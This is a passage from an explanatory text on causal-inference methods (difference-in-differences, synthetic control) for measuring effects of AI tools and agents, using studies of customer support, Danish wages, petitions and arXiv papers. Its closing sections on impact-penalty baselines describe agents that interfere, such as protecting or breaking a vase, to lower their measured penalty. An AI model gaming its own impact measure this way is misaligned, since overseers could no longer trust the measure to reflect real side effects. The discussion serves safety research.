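E[Y₂(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₁(0) | D = 1] + E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

The last term is the comparison group's change, which the evaluator can observe. The term before it is the treated group's untreated outcome in period 1. The evaluator can observe that too, but only if the treatment had no effect before it began. Economists call this assumption no anticipation.

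Announcing the agent in advance can bias this estimate. Suppose the company tells users that a cleaning agent is coming, and some of them move 10 files to their laptops before day 0. Without the announcement or the agent, the server would have started with 110 files and reached 160. The evaluator sees a start of 100 and still calculates a loss of 25, although the announcement and the agent together reduced the final count by 35. Baker and colleagues would date the treatment from the announcement, so the "before" count has to come from before anyone had heard of the agent.

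The evaluator also has to decide which units to average the effect over, and how much weight to give each. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with Medicaid, the US public health insurance program, which some states expanded to cover more low-income adults in 2014. They compare deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64 in 978 counties of those states with deaths in 1,222 counties of states that had not expanded the program by 2019. If every county counts equally, deaths rose between 2013 and 2014 by 9.3 in the expansion states and 9.1 in the others, so the estimated effect is about 0.1 after rounding. If counties are weighted by population, deaths rose by 3.7 in the expansion states and 6.3 in the others, and the estimate is −2.6, with a standard error of 1.5.

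Part of the reason is that the second calculation gives more weight to places like California, which has 5.4% of the expansion counties but 27.7% of the adults living in them. Baker and colleagues offer these figures as a teaching example, not as the best estimate of Medicaid's effect. Both weightings are valid. The first estimates the effect on the average county, and the second estimates the effect on the average adult. A company with one huge server and forty small ones faces the same choice.

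### Equal amounts or equal rates

The second server's growth of 50 files was a 62.5% increase. If the first server would have grown by the same percentage without the agent, its baseline is 100 × 1.625 = 162.5 files instead of 150, and the agent's effect is −37.5 files instead of −25.

The two assumptions agree only if both servers start with the same number of files or the second one does not grow at all. Otherwise, even the sign of the effect can depend on which one we choose. If the first server had ended with 155 files, we would estimate that the agent added 5 files if we assumed the servers grow by equal amounts, but removed 7.5 if we assumed they grow at equal rates. An economist who takes the logarithm of the outcome before running the analysis is assuming equal rates, even if no one discussed the choice.

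Baker and colleagues report a result by Roth and Sant'Anna that the scale makes no difference only if the treatment is as good as random, the distribution of untreated outcomes stays the same over time, or the situation is a mixture of the two. A growing server whose owner chose it for the agent meets none of these conditions.

The evaluator needs a reason for choosing the scale, and the best reason is an account of where the files come from. If the first server is bigger only because it is older, and both have the same number of users, it makes sense to assume that both gain the same number of files. If it is bigger because it has a quarter more users, it should gain 62.5 files while the second gains 50, so it makes sense to assume that both grow at the same rate. The example assumes that users add 10 files a day to either server, so 150 is right, but the evaluator could not learn that from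 the four numbers in the table. The choice would matter much less if the comparison server had also started with about 100 files.

### People who join after a bad spell

Random assignment makes the groups in a randomized trial comparable. The parallel trends assumption has no such mechanism to support it, and how units come to be treated can make it false.

Job training provides the classic case. People often enroll after losing a job or having their hours cut, so their earnings fall just before the program starts. Economists call this Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed it in the earnings of trainees. Suppose a worker who normally earns $2,000 a month drops to $1,400, enrolls, and earns $2,050 a year later. A comparison worker goes from $2,000 to $2,050 over the same period. Difference-in-differences gives

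(2,050 − 1,400) − (2,050 − 2,000) = 650 − 50 = 600

If the first worker would have found another job anyway, the training did nothing and the whole $600 is recovery.

The evaluator could instead use the worker's pay from before the dip. The estimated effect is then zero, which is correct if pay would have recovered without the training. But if the worker's trade had collapsed and pay would have stayed near $1,400, the training added about $600, and the estimate misses that gain. The right starting point depends on how long such setbacks last. The worker's own data can't show how long this one would have lasted without the training, because the worker took it.

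More generally, Baker and colleagues explain that large permanent differences between groups don't bias the estimate, because they cancel in the subtraction. But if the decision to treat a unit depends on recent ups and downs in its outcome, parallel trends can hold only under much stronger conditions. One such condition is that setbacks do not fade, so the best forecast of a unit's next outcome is its current outcome plus the trend both groups share.

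The same error can occur when a company installs an AI system because something was going wrong. Suppose a bad software release puts a support desk a week behind, and its manager brings in an AI system. The backlog then shrinks once the programmers fix the release. An evaluator who compares this desk with one that was never behind will credit the AI with the recovery. If managers instead give the system to teams that have just had an unusually good month, the evaluator will underestimate its effect. A better comparison would be a desk that fell behind for the same reason and did not get the AI. The evaluator should therefore ask the people who made the decision why each site got the system when it did, since the reason is seldom in the data.

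### When units start at different times

Companies often introduce a system in stages, which gives the evaluator several comparison groups but also a new source of error. In the table below, one team adopts a tool in period 2 and another in period 3. Suppose both teams would have scored 0 in every period without the tool, so each score equals the tool's effect.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
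| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early adopter | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late adopter | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between periods 1 and 2, the early adopter improves by 1 and the late adopter by 0. The estimate is 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct. Between periods 2 and 3, only the late adopter's status changes, so an analyst might use the early adopter as the comparison. The late adopter improves by 1 and the early adopter by 2, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. This estimate is negative even though the tool helped both teams in every period they had it. The early adopter was still improving because of the tool, and the calculation subtracts that improvement as if it would have happened anyway.

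Economists used to make this comparison without meaning to. They ran a single regression, called two-way fixed effects, which gives each unit its own level and each period its own common shift, and then reports one number for the treatment. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, proved that this number is a weighted average of every possible two-group, two-period comparison in the data, including those that use already-treated units as the comparison. The weights depend on the size of the groups and on when they start, with groups that start near the middle of the study counting most. Applied to the table, his formula gives each of the two comparisons a weight of one half:

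½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0

The regression would estimate the tool's effect as zero, although the true effects are 1, 3 and 1. If the early adopter had reached 4 in the last period, the estimate would be −0.5.

The regression is wrong here because the effect changes over time. If the early adopter had scored 0, 1 and 1, the late comparison would give 1 − 0 = 1 and the regression would be right. A constant effect seems a poor assumption for AI tools, because people take time to learn them and developers keep updating them.

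Analysts can also use Goodman-Bacon's decomposition to see how much a result depends on already-treated units, by plotting each comparison against its weight. He applied it to a study of whether laws that let one spouse end a marriage reduced suicide among women. The regression gave 3.08 fewer suicides per million women, but the effect grew over time, and the average reduction after the reforms was closer to 5 per million. More than a third of the information came from differences in when states changed their laws.

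Callaway and Sant'Anna's repair, in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), is to estimate a separate effect for each group and period before averaging anything. Baker and colleagues give a version that uses only units still without the treatment as the comparison. For units that start in period g, the effect in a later period t is

E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | started in g] − E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | not yet started by t]

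For the two teams, this method recovers the early adopter's effect of 1 in period 2. It can't estimate the effects in period 3, because both teams have the tool by then and neither can serve as a baseline. Adding a third team that never adopts and scores 0 throughout lets the method recover the period 3 effects of 3 and 1 as well, and the average effect is 5/3. The old regression produced an estimate with or without the third team, which made the missing comparison easy to overlook.

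The analyst still has to choose between units that never start and units that have not started yet. Units that never start may differ in some lasting way, as states that refused to expand Medicaid probably do. Units that start later may have been reacting to recent results, which brings back the dip. For Medicaid, Baker and colleagues prefer to use all units not yet treated, so that the analysis does not depend entirely on the states that held out. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies the method to open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor at different times. It concludes that Cursor sped up work in the short term and made the code more complex in the long term.

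### An assistant for customer support

The best-known study of this kind is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It covers 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. The assistant suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore.

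The introduction was staggered because each worker needed a three-hour training session, only two people could teach it, and the company had budgeted for a limited number of users. Within a team, the average share of workers with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. In total, 1,636 workers in the data had the assistant at some point.

The main outcome is the number of customer problems a worker resolves per hour. The estimated effect shrinks as the baseline improves. The subtractions in the first two rows use the study's raw averages.

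| Comparison | Effect on problems resolved per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Workers with the assistant, against workers who never got it | 2.5 − 1.7 = 0.8 |
| Workers with the assistant, against the same group beforehand | 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 |
| Regression allowing for month and location | 0.47 |
| Regression also allowing for each worker's own level and time in the job | 0.30 |

The workers who got the assistant were already better than the others, at 2.0 against 1.7, so the first row includes a difference that the assistant didn't cause. Workers also tend to get faster with practice, which probably explains some of the drop to 0.30. That 0.30 is a gain of 15.2%, the study's headline result. The least skilled and least experienced workers gained about 30%, while the most skilled got slightly faster but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

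Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether comparisons with already-treated early adopters had biased their results by rerunning the analysis with several newer estimators, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, and got similar results. The effect appeared in the first month, grew a little in the second and then held steady. When an effect levels off so quickly, such comparisons introduce little bias.

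How managers picked workers is a harder problem. If they chose people whose performance was already rising, the estimate is too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to remove the effect of these choices by using only the part of the timing that came from when a worker's company, office and team first got access. This raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.55. It is somewhat reassuring that the estimate did not fall, but it is imprecise, since a reasonable change of method nearly doubled it.

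In a pilot in August 2020, the company gave the assistant to about half of some 50 workers, chosen at random, but the researchers had no record of which workers formed the control group. They instead compared the treated workers with everyone else who lacked access, and again found similar effects. That comparison loses most of the benefit of randomization. If the company had recorded the names of the roughly 25 control workers, the pilot would have been one of the strongest pieces of evidence in the study.

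The result is good evidence that this assistant helped these workers, especially the newer ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the study covers one company and cannot show effects on wages or total employment. The model also dates from 2020. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, likewise suggests that AI can disrupt how the best workers do their jobs, so this effect may be more general.

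### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

Faster work does not necessarily lead to higher pay. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for effects of chatbots on pay and employment across Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, such as software development, journalism and teaching. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024.

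Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. Those who used chatbots without encouragement earned about 4% more. But the same gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. After subtracting them, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, with confidence intervals that exclude average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also found no effect and excluded effects larger than 1%.

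The result also held for people who used chatbots every day and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Estimates for individual occupations were also near zero, but much less precise.

The results for employment were similar. The share of early-career workers in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, but it did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The estimates rule out an effect larger than about a third of a percentage point at those workplaces, which make up 43% of the total. Adoption could therefore account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points, or about a quarter of the decline.

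Chatbot users did change occupation more often. By December 2024, their hours in their newest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. Earnings also grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed people. Humlum and Vestergaard lean toward the view that chatbots caused the switching, because the groups had followed parallel trends before ChatGPT. They acknowledge that the switching may instead have led to chatbot use, if people find chatbots especially useful when they have just started an unfamiliar job. This is hard to dismiss because the survey recorded chatbot use after most of the switching had happened.

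Self-selection could distort the pay result as well. Chatbot users' earnings were already growing slightly faster than other people's before November 2022. The baseline for the 2% bound therefore adds this earlier trend to the non-users' change, which assumes that the gap would have kept growing at the same pace. Baker and colleagues caution that such corrections replace the parallel trends assumption with a different one, which needs its own defense. Here the correction is small, and the uncorrected estimates still exclude effects larger than 3%. Humlum and Vestergaard also repeated the analysis using only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, and again found no effect.

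A deeper difficulty is known as the missing intercept. Suppose chatbots lowered pay by 3% for everyone in an occupation, users and non-users alike. The gap between the two groups would not change, so the difference-in-differences estimate would be zero. The method misses any effect that the comparison group shares, whether it comes from spillovers or from employers who freeze hiring because they expect AI to take over the work.

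Humlum and Vestergaard offer several replies. The 11 occupations' combined share of hours and earnings in the Danish economy held steady at 20%. In a model of the labor market, non-users' pay should hardly change if users' pay and workplaces' hiring do not. And 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. The steady share is the most convincing evidence, since a general fall in pay in these occupations would have reduced it. The survey answers are less convincing because respondents had to imagine their own baseline, which the developers in METR's 2025 trial did badly. The model does not account for employers who cut hiring in advance, and Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline in early-career jobs.

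Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, reached a different answer by comparing occupations with different exposure to language models, instead of comparing users with non-users. They found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared. Both results can be true, because a raise for a whole occupation would not show up in the Danish comparison, which looks within occupations. However, Denmark's steady 20% share suggests that no large raise happened there. A comparison between occupations also picks up anything else that affected exposed occupations after 2022.

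The Danish finding of no effect is therefore strong evidence only that chatbot users' pay and hours had not diverged from those of similar non-users by the end of 2024. It does not contradict the 15% gain in customer support, which measures output. Most Danish users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and more output at the same pay would fit both studies. The Danish data also end two years ago, before AI agents could do long pieces of work on their own.

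### What a designer of agents would need

An operator with many servers could use the same method on an agent. If the second server gains 10 files a day, adding its growth so far to the first server's 100 files gives the initial inaction baseline for each of the five days, without a simulator. This equivalence is an inference from the two definitions, and it holds only under parallel trends and no anticipation.

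The stepwise baseline would take more work because the operator would need servers on which the agent worked until yesterday and then stopped. An idle server that never had the agent is not a valid substitute. Baker and colleagues warn that when a treatment can turn on and off, analysts must define outcomes by the whole history of treatment, or they will make hidden assumptions about how long its effects last.

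A comparison group mainly requires comparable environments without the agent. They should have similar users and work, and go through the same holidays, software updates and outages as the environments with the agent. The agent also shouldn't be able to affect them, which rules out a server that keeps a synchronized copy of one the agent works on. No such group exists for an agent that works on the only system of its kind, or for one released to every customer at once.

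Records from before deployment matter just as much, and nobody can create them afterwards. They should begin before users hear about the agent and go back far enough to show whether the server was having an unusually bad period when the agent was deployed. Evaluators also need to measure the outcome the same way with and without the agent. If the only count of damaged files comes from the agent's log, there is no figure for the period before deployment or for the comparison group.

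Even with all this, the method yields a baseline only for a number, such as a count of files or failed logins. The deviation measures in earlier sections compare whole states, and a comparison server cannot show which files the first server would have held. Designers would have to choose a few outcomes to count and leave the agent's other effects unmeasured.

Operators could arrange a better comparison group than most economists get. The software company in the customer-support study got one by accident, because two trainers could teach only so many workers a week. An operator could introduce an agent to its servers in random order over several weeks, leaving a few without it until the end. Randomizing the order would remove the managers' choices that complicate that study's results, and the servers still without the agent would provide a baseline for each week.

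## Estimating the baseline for a single case

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT covered the whole country, which left no regions for comparison, and no other single country closely matches Italy. Synthetic control handles such cases by combining several untreated units into a weighted average that closely resembles the treated one. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) made early use of it on an AI question when they studied the ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*.

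### A server built from other servers

Suppose the owner of the server with the agent also has file counts from the two days before day 0. Three other servers have no agent, and P is the comparison server from the previous section.

| Server | Day −2 | Day −1 | Day 0 | Day 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the agent | 80 | 90 | 100 | 125 |
| P | 60 | 70 | 80 | 130 |
| Q | 120 | 130 | 140 | 190 |
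| R | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ⅔ of P plus ⅓ of Q | 80 | 90 | 100 | 150 |

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a donor pool, the untreated units that may contribute to the comparison. Here it is P, Q and R.
2. Find the weights that best reproduce the treated unit's past. If Yₜ is the treated server's count and Yⱼₜ is donor j's count, the weights wⱼ minimize Σₜ (Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)² over the days up to day 0. No weight may be negative, and they must sum to one.
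3. Keep those weights and apply them to the donors' later counts. The result is the baseline.

In this example an exact fit exists. The treated server gained 10 files a day, as did P and Q, while R gained none. The weighted average therefore gains 10 a day only if P and Q have all the weight. To start at 80, it needs 60w + 120(1 − w) = 80, where w is P's weight, so w is 2/3. On day 5 the baseline is

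⅔ × 130 + ⅓ × 190 = 150

and the agent's effect is 125 − 150 = −25 files.

R gets no weight even though it held 100 files on day 0, the same number as the treated server. An evaluator who picked the server whose file count was closest that day would have chosen R and concluded that the agent added 25 files.

The synthetic server also removes the need to choose between equal amounts and equal rates of growth, the choice described in the previous section. It starts from 100 files, like the real one, so growth of 50 files and growth of 50% give the same baseline.

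### Why not just subtract?

P and Q both gain 10 files a day, so difference-in-differences with either one would also have given −25. Synthetic control is more useful when units react differently to the same event. Suppose a quarter ends on day 4, and accountants then upload 30 extra files to Q, 10 to the treated server and none to P. Without the agent, the treated server would have reached 160. Difference-in-differences gives a baseline of 150 with P and 180 with Q. The synthetic server reaches ⅔ × 130 + ⅓ × 220 = 160, which is correct.

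Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, justify the method with a model of this kind. Leaving out the characteristics that the evaluator can measure, a unit's untreated outcome is

Yᵢₜ(0) = δₜ + λₜμᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here δₜ is whatever affects every unit equally at time t, and εᵢₜ is noise. μᵢ is a lasting trait that nobody measured, such as the share of accountants, and λₜ is how much that trait matters at time t. If λₜ never changes, the model reduces to parallel trends. Otherwise, the donors' weighted average of μ must equal the treated unit's μ.

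Nobody can check that directly, but a long history helps. A synthetic server with too few accountants would have fallen behind the real server at every earlier quarter-end. If the synthetic server followed the real one through ten quarter-ends, it probably has about the right mix. The three days in the table include no quarter-end, so the correct result in this example was luck.

### Why the weights cannot be negative

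Suppose the pool contained only P and a smaller server S, with 50, 60 and 70 files. No average of the two equals 80, 90 and 100. Three times P minus twice S fits perfectly, but if P's users happened to upload 10 extra files on day 5, that baseline would rise by 30. With weights between 0 and 1, a chance change in one donor's count can never move the baseline by more than the change itself. The best fit with such weights puts all the weight on P and is 20 files short every day, so the evaluator can at least see that the pool is unsuitable.

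Ordinary regression has no such safeguard. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, compares regression with synthetic control in estimating how reunification in 1990 affected income per person in West Germany. Synthetic West Germany is 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands, and the other 11 countries in the pool get zero weight. Regression uses almost all 16 and gives negative weights to Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Someone who knows the Austrian economy can judge whether it belongs in the comparison, but a weight of minus 9% on Greece is much harder to interpret.

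### California without its tobacco program

In November 1988, California's voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Abadie and colleagues used the method to estimate how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without the measure.

They removed from the donor pool four states that later began large tobacco control programs, seven that raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia. That left 38 states, which they weighted to match California on cigarette sales in three earlier years and on cigarette prices, income, beer consumption and the share of young people. The weights were 33.4% for Utah, 23.4% for Nevada, 19.9% for Montana, 16.4% for Colorado and 6.9% for Connecticut.

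| Packs sold per person | California | Synthetic California | Average of the 38 states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |

The rest of the country made a poor baseline because, as the last column shows, California's sales were already falling faster than other states' before the program began. The synthetic state's sales tracked California's closely for 19 years, and then California's fell below them. Between 1989 and 2000, Californians bought an average of almost 20 fewer packs per person a year than the baseline, a drop of about 25%. By 2000 the gap was about 26 packs.

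To judge whether a gap this large could be chance, Abadie and colleagues built a synthetic version of each of the 38 other states, as if that state had also passed the program in 1988, and measured the gap. Some states have no good synthetic version. New Hampshire, for example, had the highest sales in the pool every year, so no average of other states could match it. Because a large gap after 1988 means little if the state already had a large gap before, they divided each state's average squared gap after the program by its average squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states. The chance of picking the state with the highest ratio at random is 1/39, or 0.026.

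That figure would be a true probability only if California had been chosen at random. Otherwise it describes how unusual California was among these states. The size of the donor pool also limits how low the figure can go. The server example has three donors, so the treated server could at best rank first of four, and the figure could not fall below 0.25 however many files the agent deleted.

*Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (2019) questions how reliable the ranking is. Donors can match a treated unit partly because of temporary highs or lows, then drift back toward their usual levels. After adjusting for this, the paper finds that the California estimate is almost the same size but no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

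Nevada is another reason to doubt the baseline, because it borders California and makes up almost a quarter of it. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) lists Nevada among the states where Californians might have gone to buy cheaper cigarettes. Every extra pack sold per Nevadan would raise the baseline by 0.234 packs and make the program look more effective. Abadie and colleagues cited evidence that long distances kept such shopping rare. They worried more that anti-smoking attitudes had spread from California to the donor states, which would have made the program look less effective than it was.

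### How a good fit can mislead

A poor fit is the easiest failure to notice. Abadie advises against using the method if no weighted average comes close to the treated unit's past. Matching changes or growth rates instead of levels sometimes helps, but it can amplify noise.

A good fit from a short history is more dangerous. Suppose the owner adds a fourth donor, T, whose users finished uploading an old archive on day 0. T's counts up to then were 80, 90 and 100 files, the same as the treated server's, and T stays at 100 afterward. Putting all the weight on T fits the past data perfectly, but so do the old mix of P and Q and any blend of the two. On day 5 these baselines range from 100 to 150, so the estimated effect ranges from +25 to −25, and the past data give no reason to prefer one baseline to another. Three months of counts would almost certainly have shown that T was a poor match for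 the treated server.

More donors make such coincidences more likely, because the method has more ways to match random ups and downs that will not recur. Abadie therefore recommends a small pool of units that resemble the treated one, a long run of earlier data, and good predictors besides the outcome itself, but very old data can hurt if the units have changed since. Similar donors also reduce errors from averaging extremes. For example, a mix of a tiny server and an enormous one may match a medium-sized server's file count but not its response to a full disk.

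His other conditions concern the setting:

- The effect must be large compared with the treated unit's ordinary fluctuations. If a country's output moves by 1% for unrelated reasons, one country's data will not reveal an AI release that adds 0.5%.
- There must be no anticipation, as in difference-in-differences.
- The data must continue for long enough afterwards for the effect to appear.
- The donors must be free of the treatment, of its spillovers, and of large shocks of their own that would not have hit the treated unit.

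The weights in synthetic control depend only on data from before the treatment, so an evaluator can publish them before anyone knows the outcome. Many methods lack this protection against adjusting the analysis to get a preferred result.

### Allowing a constant gap

*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) combines synthetic control with the method in the previous section. The weighted average of donors only has to run parallel to the treated unit's past. For the pool of P and S, which synthetic control could not fit, P plus a constant 20 files matches the past exactly and gives a baseline of 130 + 20 = 150. The method also weights the earlier periods, so the "before" level comes mostly from periods that predict the donors' later outcomes well. It spreads the weight over more donors, so the result depends less on any one of them.

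In their 2020 draft, the three methods give different answers for California:

| Method | Effect on packs per person per year | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

Arkhangelsky and colleagues distrust the difference-in-differences estimate because sales trends in California and the other states were clearly not parallel before 1989. They argue that synthetic difference-in-differences is often more credible than synthetic control when the two differ. All three methods show a fall in sales, but the synthetic difference-in-differences estimate is half the size of the difference-in-differences estimate and less than two standard errors from zero. Proposition 99 probably reduced cigarette sales, but the size of the reduction is not settled.

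### An AI tool on a petition website

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Everyone in the United States, Great Britain and Canada got access on October 2, and Australians got it eleven weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this delay to estimate the tool's effects. They registered their main analysis in advance, confirmed the launch dates with the company, and left out 26 weeks when Change.org was testing the tool on an unknown share of users.

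The main method was difference-in-differences, with Australia as the comparison. Access to the tool added about 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, and made petitions more alike. It did not make them more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3).

All of this depends on Australia being a good stand-in for three other countries. As a check, Corpus and colleagues ran a synthetic control analysis that added New Zealand and India as donors, and got consistent results. This agreement makes it less likely that something peculiar to Australia produced the result. But with so few donor countries, a ranking like California's would not be very informative.

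Australians could already write petitions with ChatGPT, so the baseline is a petition site with no built-in AI tool, whose users can still use other AI tools. The estimate is still valid if people in all four countries used those other tools about equally, and Corpus and colleagues found similar levels of AI use before the launch. It does not measure the overall effect of AI on petitions.

### When every donor adopts AI

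The comparison ended once Australia had the tool. Any study of AI loses its comparison more gradually if its donors are free to adopt AI. Suppose P and Q also get agents, and each agent removes 25 files. P and Q then end at 105 and 165, the baseline falls to 125, and the estimated effect on the first server is zero. The baseline still fits the past perfectly, because the donors adopted agents afterwards.

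*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) illustrates the problem with monthly counts of papers in 20 fields on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. The mathematics list had 47,127 entries from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. For a baseline, Nee, Zhong and Ni combined 18 other fields, mostly in physics, into a "synthetic mathematics", using data up to the end of 2025. This baseline had 42,113 entries for January to August 2026, so the actual count was 11.9% higher.

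The gap seems real. Mathematics ranked first among the 15 fields that the method could fit well enough, and the estimate stayed between 9.6% and 14.9% with other well-fitting pools and starting years. Still, when Nee and colleagues repeated the exercise for the same months of 2025, they got a gap of −6.6%, so the method can be off by more than half the size of the 2026 result. A pool of six fields outside physics gave −3.4% for 2026, but they rejected it because it had followed mathematics badly before 2026. That is the right reason to reject a pool, and their rule did not depend on the 2026 result.

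But physicists use AI too, so the 11.9% leaves out any growth that AI caused in all the fields alike, which is the missing intercept again. Nee and colleagues say plainly that it is not the share caused by AI. If AI caused the whole gap, its full effect on mathematics follows from

1 + full effect = (1 + gap) × (1 + effect on the donors)

If AI had raised output in the donor fields by 10%, the full effect on mathematics would be 1.119 × 1.10 − 1, or about 23%. Nobody knows how much AI raised output in the donor fields, but an evaluator can try a range of plausible values and report the resulting range of effects. The gap may also have other causes, such as changes in arXiv's rules for who may submit.

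Extending the field's own trend without using donors is worse, because the estimate depends on the year the trend starts. Nee and colleagues projected mathematics forward from its growth before ChatGPT. The 2026 count was 36.8% above the projection when they started the trend in 2018, and 62.1% above it when they started in 2020.

Another option is to use donors that AI hasn't affected, even if they are not places or people. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tests whether ChatGPT has changed how people talk. No comparable population has gone unexposed to ChatGPT, so the donors are words. For each word that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, the paper builds a synthetic control from words that ChatGPT and people use about equally often. It excludes the word's synonyms, because speakers who pick up the word may stop using them.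 *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) takes a similar approach to a law against sexual deepfakes, comparing a website's deepfake forum with 32 other forums on the site.

Both designs assume that the treatment does not affect the donors, but ChatGPT may be changing the neutral words too. Donors must also resemble the treated case. The fields least touched by AI are probably those whose work is least like mathematics, so a pool that is safely untreated may not match it well.

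A staggered introduction, like Change.org's, avoids much of this, as long as the delay is longer than the effect takes to appear. Eleven weeks was enough to see petitions get longer, but it would be far too short to see wages change.

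## Allowing for chance and for reactions to the agent

Side-effect research usually treats the baseline as a single path, for example one on which the server would have held 150 files without the agent. But when chance plays a part, the world could have taken many paths without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, partly because of this the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. Compared with the path on which the AI stayed off, the AI has changed who governs. Armstrong and Levinstein think its impact should still count as low, because many minor events could have swung such a close election.

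### When every action changes almost everything

Many real environments are chaotic, meaning that a tiny disturbance grows until the whole state looks different. Every action then leads far from the baseline and gets a large penalty. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the agent will do nothing unless the designer gives the penalty very little weight. With so little weight, the agent may cause real damage, because damage and a harmless change in the weather get similar penalties. The problem is worst when ordinary actions such as moving set off the changes. It is also worse for agents that predict well, since they foresee more of the differences their actions will make.

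One remedy is to describe the world more coarsely. Armstrong and Levinstein do this with a long list of variables, treating two worlds as the same if they agree on every variable. The list can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation, but it can't include the AI's own electricity use, which directly reveals whether the AI is on.

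Lindner and colleagues see two limits to this. Chaos can also affect coarse variables, as it does in the weather, even one as coarse as the winner of an election. An advanced agent might also change how it represents the world to improve its predictions, and the designer would then no longer control how coarse the description is.

The other remedy, which Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty also uses, is to compare probabilities instead of paths. If nobody can predict which way breakfast will sway the voter, Alice's chance of winning is about the same whether the AI is on or off, so the penalty is close to zero. If the AI could predict that apricots would win the vote for Alice, her chance would rise and so would the penalty. That seems right, because the AI could then use breakfast to choose the winner. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probability of each state under the agent's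 actions with its probability under the baseline's actions, averaging over every disturbance that doesn't come from the agent. As of 2021, they knew of no method that did this.

### Giving both worlds the same luck

Comparing probabilities can also hide damage. In the appendix to their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a room with a vase. A person walks in and has a 10% chance of knocking the vase over. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and it should not break the vase in the other 90% of cases.

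They would therefore compare the agent's world with a baseline with the same random seed. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of "random" numbers. The person would then knock the vase over in both worlds or in neither, unless the agent changes something.

The table compares three agents. The third catches the vase whenever the person would have knocked it over, but breaks it in one-ninth of the other cases, so the vase still breaks 10% of the time. The first and last rows give the chance that the outcome for the vase differs from the baseline, and the middle row gives the difference in the probability of a broken vase. The calculations are not from the paper.

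| Baseline | Agent does nothing | Agent always protects the vase | Agent catches some vases and breaks others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One separate random run | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Probabilities | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A run with the same seed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Only the shared seed gives all three agents the right penalty. A separate random run penalizes even an idle agent, because the person may knock the vase over in one run and not in the other. The agent can lower that penalty by protecting the vase, so it again has an incentive to interfere. Comparing probabilities removes that incentive but gives the third agent no penalty, even though that agent changed the outcome in a fifth of cases.

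However, a shared seed does not help with the election, because the apricots still elect Alice when both worlds use the same seed. Sharing a seed removes differences that the agent did not cause, while comparing probabilities discounts differences that it caused but could not have foreseen. A designer could get some of both benefits by comparing probabilities given what the agent knows when it acts. Catching the vase would then count as a change, because the third agent sees that the vase is about to fall and lowers the chance of a broken vase from 1 to 0. The breakfast would still count for almost nothing. This combination is an inference from the two proposals, and it depends on knowing what the agent could predict.

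### Why a trial cannot count the people harmed

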